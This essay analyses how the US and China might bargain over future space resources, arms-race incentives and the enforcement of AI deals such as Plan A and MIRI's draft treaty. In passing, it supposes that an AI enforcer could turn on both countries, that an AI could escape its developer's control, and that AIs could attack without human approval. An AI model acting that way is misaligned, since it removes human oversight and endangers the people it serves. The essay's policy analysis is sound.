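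The two sides can also value resources differently. At even odds, a power that values resources in proportion to their amount would insist on at least half, while a rival that values them logarithmically would accept 100 units. Many deals would satisfy both, but most of them favour the side more willing to take risks. Forethought gives a similar example with Annie, who doesn't mind risk, and Bob, who does. Each will own 100 units if times are good and 10 if they are bad. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units in good times and she will give him 8 in bad times. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 to 66, while Bob's gain is worth only about 4 guaranteed units to him.

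How much each power expects to keep if it loses matters as much as the scale. Even on the logarithmic scale, if both expected the winner to leave the loser 1,000 units anyway, an even split would suit both only when each had between about a 27 and a 73 per cent chance of winning.

A leader seems much more likely to accept the smaller deal. On the logarithmic scale, a leader with odds of 95 per cent would turn down an even split, but the guaranteed tenth would raise the value of its position from 6,310 units to about 8,060. How much the guarantee would weaken the motive to race depends on how the sides expect to settle the other 8,000 units. If they expect to fight over them, the motive to prepare for the fight falls by about three quarters, because losing is no longer a disaster. If they expect to divide them in proportion to their odds, the motive at even odds falls by only a fifth.

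### When each side expects to win

The calculations so far assume that the two powers agree on each side's chance of winning. If both are optimistic, they can still reach a deal if they are strongly risk-averse. On the logarithmic scale, two powers that each believe they have a 90 per cent chance of winning would each want at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 units are enough for both. On the square-root scale, an even split fails once both put their chances above about 70 per cent. If they value resources in proportion to the amount, it fails as soon as both think they are even slightly more likely to win than to lose.

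The United States and China could both be confident about their prospects today. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of Plan A, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but says China leads in other areas, including batteries, solar panels, power plants, humanoid robots and industrial robots. The critic doubts that a rising power would accept an agreement as intrusive as the plan's to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect. One of the plan's authors conceded in reply that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to. He thought the side that is falling behind generally wants a deal more than the leader does.

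Disagreement about how the odds will change may be a bigger obstacle to a deal than disagreement about today's odds. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the leader is sure its odds will rise to 95 per cent, while the follower is sure the leader's odds will fall to 65 per cent. The leader holds out for 8,154 units and the follower for 4,814. Their demands total nearly 13,000 units, but only 10,000 are available, so both wait, although each would be far better off with a deal than a race.

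Secrecy and bluffing prolong such disagreements. Meirowitz and colleagues mention the fake missiles that Soviet jets carried in parades and the cardboard tanks that Serbian forces put in towns during NATO's air raids.

Other disagreements could help the two sides reach a deal. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), a forum summary of Forethought's paper, OscarD suggests that the two powers build one superintelligence together instead of splitting the universe. Each would have some influence over the AI's values, or they would agree on a process of moral reflection for it to follow. If each government sincerely believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own system, each will expect to get most of what it wants. The proposal depends on both governments having that much faith in their own ideals and trusting the AI's design.

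### If nobody would win outright

Forethought assumes that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage if there is no deal. A leader that instead expects a later settlement has less to fear from waiting.

Suppose a leader has odds of 60 per cent and expects the eventual shares to equal the odds. If its odds stay the same, it will get 6,000 units later, so it should refuse an even split that gives it 5,000 now. It would accept the even split only if its odds might still change a great deal. If they are equally likely to end up at 90 or 30 per cent, waiting is worth about 5,200 units to it, so it still refuses. If they are equally likely to end up at 95 or 25 per cent, waiting is worth about 4,870 units, so it accepts.

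Forethought's argument works best on a government that fears losing everything, but the proposed remedy is meant for a government that is building capacity because it expects a settlement. That government is harder to persuade, at least while it is ahead.

The risk of a shared catastrophe gives the stronger side a reason to agree. Suppose that racing might produce an uncontrolled AI that leaves each power with 1 unit. On the logarithmic scale, even a side that was certain to beat its rival should prefer an even split if the deal would remove a risk of catastrophe above about 7.5 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt on similar grounds. It acknowledges that its proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would impose costs on industry, but argues that racing is more dangerous.

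Agreeing to divide future resources would not by itself remove the risk, since both sides could keep building as fast as before. Michael Dickens, another commenter on the forum summary, would prefer that they agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe, and decide afterwards what it should do. If the leader is motivated mainly by the danger, a pause addresses that concern more directly.

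### A payment for the lead rewards the lead

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China with the concessions Washington is least likely to make, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a grand bargain to end the broad competition over AI "neither realistic nor desirable" and recommends narrow talks about extreme risks.

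Paying the leader might make a division acceptable in Washington. But a leader with 80 per cent odds can ask for 6,503 units only because it is strong, so the payment restores the motive to build up before bargaining.

The strength of that motive depends on when the talks happen. If the two sides split the surplus equally, raising a side's odds from 50 to 51 per cent gains it about 9 units out of 10,000, while raising them from 80 to 81 per cent gains it about 77. Each side therefore has less to gain from a last-minute build-up if talks begin while the race is close, and there is also more surplus to share.

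A long period between the first serious talk of a deal and its signing would be dangerous, because everyone would know that their strength would soon affect the terms. The British government ordered its G3 battlecruisers in such a period. In the model of Meirowitz and colleagues, the prospect of direct peace talks can lead more states to arm. A mediator in their model reduces this effect but must still offer armed states better terms than unarmed ones, because the armed states would otherwise go to war.

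The high stakes of a permanent division may also prolong the talks. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. States that care more about the future can sustain a deal more easily, but they also have more reason to hold out for a good one. For example, if a deal would bring a side 50 units a year and holding out for a year would raise this to 55, the side would lose 50 units by waiting and gain 5 in each later year. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the deal then lasted more than ten years. For a division of space that might last for millions of years, holding out could be worthwhile for decades, and both sides would keep building capacity during that time.

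Fearon's argument weakens Forethought's conclusion that both sides should sign quickly. The surplus shrinks with delay, leaving less for the two sides to share, but each may hope that the other will give way first. A deal with modest stakes, such as the guaranteed tenth, gives them less to hold out for.

### Objections to deciding early

Even if the leading country were willing to sign a deal now, doing so might be unwise. Nobody knows yet what space resources will be useful for, or what people will want after years of advice from superhuman AIs. Forethought compares early deals to the long-term contracts that the law stops children from signing. It also cites the vouchers for shares in national wealth that the Russian government gave every citizen in the 1990s. Most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became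 extremely rich.

Forethought suggests several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. People might have to show that they understand a deal before they sign it. A cap could stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10 per cent of their future resources. The parties could also let a future AI model cancel the deal if it judged that they had made a bad mistake, given what they knew at the time.

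A cap can be applied to states fairly easily. Cancellation is harder to apply, because in any even split one side may later discover that it would have won the race. That side will regret signing, even though signing was sensible at the time. This kind of regret is not meant to count under the clause, but the side that feels it will probably also be the stronger one, with the best means of pressing its case.

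Review dates have a similar weakness. The Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which Forethought thinks may have made it possible for countries to sign. The LessWrong post *How to make the future better* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members reauthorise them, and gives the example of Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. An institution can expire without starting a race, but when a division of resources expires, the stronger side may set the next terms, which could give each side a reason to race before then.

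Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Forethought that if a future arbiter is wise enough to cancel bad deals, the parties could leave almost everything to it. They would agree now only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to apply them fairly. This would avoid many early mistakes, but "a fair share" is vague enough that each side can hope its strength will influence how the phrase is interpreted. The critic of Plan A sees a similar problem in that scenario, where nations decide what is too unsafe to allow by a majority vote weighted by bargaining power.

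Governments could also postpone the question. The essay *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting attempts to grab resources there, to keep options open. A delay without agreed shares would prevent premature decisions, but both powers would still expect a division later and have reason to compete for it, much as fishing crews compete when only the total catch is capped.

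The objection from outsiders is harder to answer. Forethought defends early deals partly because both parties gain and nobody else is hurt, but two governments that divide space are dividing something other people could have used. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who get access to AI and a share of the wealth. A commenter in the discussion of the critique argues that whoever holds power when a plan begins can always choose a version that shuts everyone else out. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario's property rights in space would make the pre-AGI distribution of wealth permanent, with an underclass that is rich by today's standards but can never catch up.

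An early deal could at least leave a substantial share for the rest of the world. If the two powers set aside a fifth of the 10,000 units for everyone else and took 4,000 each, both would still prefer the deal to racing as long as each had between about a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of winning. They might not set anything aside, since outsiders would have little leverage over either of them. But if they waited until one side had a 95 per cent chance of winning, that side would demand at least 6,310 units, leaving the other power and the rest of the world to share the remainder.

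## Whether the promise would hold

Even after two powers have signed a fixed division, each has a reason to keep building if it thinks the deal may fail. Suppose the two equal sides in the earlier model promise to split a prize worth *V* evenly, but with probability *q* the promise fails and the outcome depends entirely on strength. The probability of failure then replaces the weight of strength in the earlier formula, so each side spends *qV*/4. With a prize of 100 units and a 50% chance of failure, each spends 12.5, half of what it would spend with no promise.

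If the promise covers only a fraction *f* of the prize and strength decides the rest, each side spends (1 − *f*(1 − *q*))*V*/4.

| Part of the prize covered | Each spends if failure is impossible | Each spends at a 10% chance of failure | Each spends at a 50% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 10 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 20.5 | 22.5 |

A fairly reliable promise covering 60 per cent of the prize reduces the build-up slightly more than a promise that covers all of it but has an even chance of failing.

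One side may doubt the promise more than the other. If A thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of failing and B thinks 10 per cent, A spends about 6.9 units and B about 1.4. If the promise then failed, A would get five sixths of the prize. A government that trusts a deal therefore still has to worry about how much its rival trusts the deal.

If a broken promise leads to a fight, an unreliable promise of equal shares could cause more arming than a reliable promise of unequal ones. On Forethought's logarithmic scale, the motive to build at even odds was 4 if the powers expected a fight, and 0.87 if they expected to divide resources in proportion to their odds of winning. A fixed division with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing into a fight leaves a motive of 2, more than twice as strong as under a reliable proportional division. On these assumptions, the fixed division produces a weaker motive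 only if its chance of ending in a fight is below about 22 per cent.

### Retaliation and end dates

No court can make a superpower keep its promises, so the simplest form of enforcement is for each side to punish the other for cheating. Forethought suggests that the two powers grow at rates that roughly preserve the agreed balance, and that each retaliate if the other grows too fast. Suppose that each receives 50 units a year under the deal. Cheating would bring 80 units for one year, after which retaliation would cut both sides to 25. The cheater gains 30 units in the first year but loses 25 in every later year, so it is worse off overall by the second year of retaliation.

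This works only if no single act of cheating can win the whole contest, because a defeated rival cannot retaliate. On the logarithmic scale, a power that holds half of the total has a reason to break the deal once its chance of taking everything passes about 92 per cent. The same limit applied when it signed, but to keep the deal, its chance has to stay within that limit for as long as the deal lasts.

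Keeping both sides vulnerable makes it harder for either to break the deal decisively. Forethought points out that the ABM Treaty did this by limiting missile defences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar arrangement for AI, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for dominance before it succeeds. But the missiles and hacking tools that a state would need for sabotage would also strengthen its position if the deal failed, so enforcing the deal this way gives both sides a publicly defensible reason to keep building them.

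The parties must also know what to balance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the count-and-cap methods of arms control do not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent. Two countries with equal numbers of chips could still come to differ widely in AI capability.

A deal with an end date commits the parties to less, but it leaves the later division open. Nearly all the resources of space would probably be obtained after the roughly 20 years that Forethought considers, so such a deal might resemble the last row of the table, in which each side still spends at least 20 of the original 25 units. The parties may also fail to agree on a successor. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Virtual Briefing*,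 2026).

Two governments could avoid a final year by extending the deal annually, so that it always had 20 years left. Either could still refuse an extension, but the other would then have 20 years' warning. That would remove the last-minute rush, though 20 years is also long enough for an arms race.

### Binding oneself with AI

Each side could instead hand some of its decisions to AI systems that enforce the terms against their own government. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even after a successful first strike. An AI could respond proportionately to small violations and could damage its owner's resources if the owner broke the deal.

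In the earlier 100-unit example, A had an 80 per cent chance of victory and valued a war at 60 units and an even split at 50. If A's AI would destroy more than 10 units of A's resources whenever A attacked, A would do better to keep the deal. But if A became certain to win without losses, the AI would have to destroy more than 50. The penalty must therefore grow with A's strength, and A must leave the AI able to inflict it.

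B also has to believe that the system would act. Forethought acknowledges that inspectors may find it hard to tell what the other side's AI really does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, says in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that nobody can say with certainty how a current AI would behave in situations unlike its training. A government's first breach of a treaty with a rival superpower would be very unlike ordinary training. Better methods may be developed, but Forethought's argument for early deals requires the parties to sign while the enforcement is still largely untested.

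With a jointly built enforcer, neither side would have to trust the other's machine. The United States and China would create a separate military, strong enough to deter either country and controlled by AIs that both had helped to design. In the past, anyone who captured such a force could have used it to rule the world. Forethought hopes that AI commanders could be tamper-proof and that both countries could verify their motives. If the countries misjudged those motives, the enforcer could turn on both of them, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*.

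Developers could go further and build one AI together. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that they would find it much harder to back out of a joint system than out of an agreement between separate ones. A single system would also remove bargaining between AIs. But the partners would have to run a joint organisation, which quickly becomes harder to coordinate as their number grows. The article's author knew of no case in which rivals had merged their projects to solve a coordination problem. Countries did build Concorde and the CERN physics laboratory together, but largely to share costs.

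The partners would also have to bargain over whose goals the joint AI pursued and how large a stake each received. A country that brought more chips could ask for a larger stake. If everyone expected a merger, they would therefore have a reason to build more capacity first, even though merging would remove the reward for building afterwards. The European Union's members tied themselves together gradually, which made leaving harder, although Britain left in 2020.

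### Plan A and the stock that survives a breakdown

Plan A, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, combines several of these methods. It describes in unusual detail how a deal between the United States and China could be enforced and how it might fail.

Under the plan, progress in AI software largely pauses from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted permission from the other side to keep running. If either country breaks the deal, the other withholds permission and destroys the violator's data centres. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

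One of them estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously declining within ten years. In the model, each side spends 12.5 units when the chance of failure is even. That figure may be a little high for Plan A, because a deal could decline without strength deciding everything.

Governments would also have to agree to such a deal first. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, the team behind Plan A puts the chance of that plan or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. If a fixed division were as likely to be adopted, the chance that governments would adopt it and it would last a decade would be only 2.5 to 10 per cent. A side deciding today how much to build would then spend between 22.5 and 24.4 units instead of 25.

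The growth in compute makes a breakdown more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the increase at about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. The rival would have to detect the violation and destroy the data centres within that time.

China might also decide not to enforce the deal. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, and here it would discourage enforcement, since China would hesitate to destroy American data centres if it expected to lose its own in return. Forethought adds that the two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. That could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting AIs attack without waiting for human approval,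 but this would make a false alarm catastrophic. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the critic points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

To limit the damage, each country would keep some compute in "cold storage" that would survive the destruction. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a breakdown should return the world to roughly its position before the deal, so the countries would set these reserves in proportion to their earlier strength.

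| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute in 2040 if the deal lasts | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of the reserve if it breaks down | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The reserve gives each side a reason to build before the deal. A chip bought before signing would add to its owner's reserve for as long as the deal lasted, while a chip bought afterwards would be lost if the deal broke down. If China had doubled its compute before signing and nobody else had bought more, America's advantage in the reserve would be five to one instead of ten to one. In the model, each side would still spend 12.5 units if the deal had an even chance of breaking down, but it would spend them all before the deal began.

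Equal reserves would remove this reward, but Washington would be reluctant to accept them. They would also tempt China to end the deal, because a breakdown would leave it level with a country that once had ten times as much compute. Proportional reserves would tempt America instead, because a breakdown in 2040 would increase its advantage over China from less than two to one to ten to one. Basing the reserves on a date before the talks began would stop both countries from buying chips to improve their fallback, but it would not reduce the temptation to break the deal.

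Hidden chips could also upset the balance between the reserves. Another member of the team estimates that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. That amount would hardly affect the balance while the deal held. But if the project kept taking 0.5 per cent as the total grew 100-fold, by 2033 its hidden stock would equal half of all the compute that existed before the deal. Added to China's agreed reserve of 8 units, that stock would give it 58 units to America's 80 after the destruction.

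A covert project would have to divert new chips every year to keep up, which would make it easier to find. According to the plan, such a project would fall far behind the open ones, and in its scenario inspectors are very confident by 2040 that none exists. Still, a country that expected a breakdown would have a strong reason to hide chips, and would gain most from them if both sides carried out the promised destruction.

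Strength could also help a country while the deal lasted. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to learn on the job in 2031. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees that both countries will ban it. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that agreements normally exist to replace this sort of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes is meant to do. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would improve on the present situation even without such rules, and that he would welcome a better procedure. Without one, extra capacity could help a country win arguments about what the deal allows. Friedman likewise says that a shared fear of AI does not settle who sets the capability thresholds or who receives the gains after a slowdown.

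### A treaty that takes the chips away

MIRI's draft treaty deals differently with countries that leave. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above 10²², and supervise any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would also restrict research, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, hardware too weak to be dangerous today could, in five years, do work that now takes 243 times as much computation.

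A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then worked on superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. The remaining members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

Under Plan A's fallback, a country with more compute before the deal would have more after a breakdown. The MIRI draft would leave a departing country with almost no compute, whatever it had owned before. If every country expected this rule to hold, none would buy chips now to improve its position after withdrawing.

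It is much harder to believe when the departing country is the United States or China. Those two would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. Since inspections of suspicious sites need the council's approval, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would run its own intelligence operation and could attack without the council's consent if it had credible evidence of a violation. The council would review the attack afterwards. In practice, the treaty's strongest members would have to deter each other. An arsenal would still be useful for enforcing the treaty and for surviving an attempt to enforce it. The draft cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear weapons programme despite sanctions.

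The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. A bridge power that wanted a veto would therefore have a reason to acquire leverage first, much as countries opened Antarctic stations to qualify for a vote. Because the treaty postpones superintelligence without settling who would eventually own what, its members might expect to bargain over that when the halt ended. Strict limits on AI would make it harder for members to prepare by building compute, but they could still build factories, rockets and weapons.

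### What a developer could promise alone

A developer could promise now, without waiting for a treaty, to give away part of any enormous profits from AGI, which would make winning worth less to it. The effect on the race depends on who else makes the promise and who receives the money.

Suppose two equal developers are competing for profits of 100 units, which they will divide in proportion to capacity. Without any promise, each spends 25 on capacity. If one pledges a fifth of its winnings to the public, it spends about 19.8 and its rival still spends about 24.7. If both make that pledge, each spends 20. If they instead pledge a fifth of their winnings to each other, each spends 15, because each extra unit a developer wins also reduces the payment it receives from its rival. Sharing with a rival therefore reduces spending more than sharing with the public does, but competition law might well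 prevent such an agreement.

The law may not help much to enforce the promise either. According to Forethought, people in most common-law countries generally cannot assign income expected from a contract that does not yet exist. Escrow, in which a third party holds money until it is due, cannot hold profits that nobody has earned yet. A company might do better to give some of its existing shares to an independent trust. The trust would own the shares even if later managers opposed the original promise, and their value would rise with the company's profits.

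A successor could still evade the promise. New owners might move the best models to another company, or issue so many new shares that the trust's stake became trivial. The original contract could forbid both, but its drafters would have to anticipate every way of moving the profits.

Governments are a bigger problem, since a private pledge does not stop a state from changing the tax law or taking over the company. A state that seized the AI for national security reasons would probably want the profits and the bargaining power as well. A foreign government therefore could not infer much from a developer's promise about what the developer's country would do in a later settlement, and would have little reason to buy fewer chips because of it.

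The promise would also not bind an AI that had escaped its developer's control. A developer could try to train its AI to honour the promise, but according to the MIRI draft, nobody can directly adjust a model to give it a chosen goal. An AI still under control would pay if its owners told it to, so payment would depend on the owners keeping their promise.

The promise in OpenAI's charter to help a rival that nears AGI first is different because it concerns the race itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees good reason to believe OpenAI adopted it to prevent a development race. But a company that had spent years competing with a rival could easily decide the rival did not meet the charter's conditions on values and safety.

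### Commitments that are possible now

Governments could start with the inspections that any larger deal would need. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than 10 billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. The process in the MIRI draft would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. The channel for AI incidents agreed in the 2026 US-China talks is a small step of this kind.

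Some early measures would do more to prevent an intelligence explosion than to weaken the bargaining motive. One proposal would let developers use no more than 20 per cent of their compute for research and require them to use the rest to serve customers. That would slow research, but a country would still own just as many chips and could switch them to other work if a deal failed.

Developers could also agree on how their AIs will bargain with one another, for example by adopting common rules for high-stakes negotiations and testing their systems together before release. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects such an agreement to need little enforcement, because AIs with incompatible rules would harm both sides. Each developer might still hold out for the rules that suited it best. The agreement could make a fight less likely if a promised division failed, although it would not set anyone's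 share. On the logarithmic scale, the danger of a fight drives most of the arming.

Both powers could also make a small promise that would be easy to keep, such as guaranteeing each other a tenth of future resources. In the simple model, this reduces spending only from 25 to 20, even if both trust the promise completely. It has more effect on governments that fear losing everything, and if both kept it for a few years, they would have some evidence about whether to trust a larger promise.

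A public register of AI chips could be useful sooner, because it would make cheating on a later deal harder and give negotiators a record of what each side owned on a particular day. It could also start a rush to buy chips if governments suspected that the register would later determine their shares. To prevent that, governments could agree when they set up the register that chips bought after a cutoff date, which would already have passed, would never count towards anyone's share or reserve.
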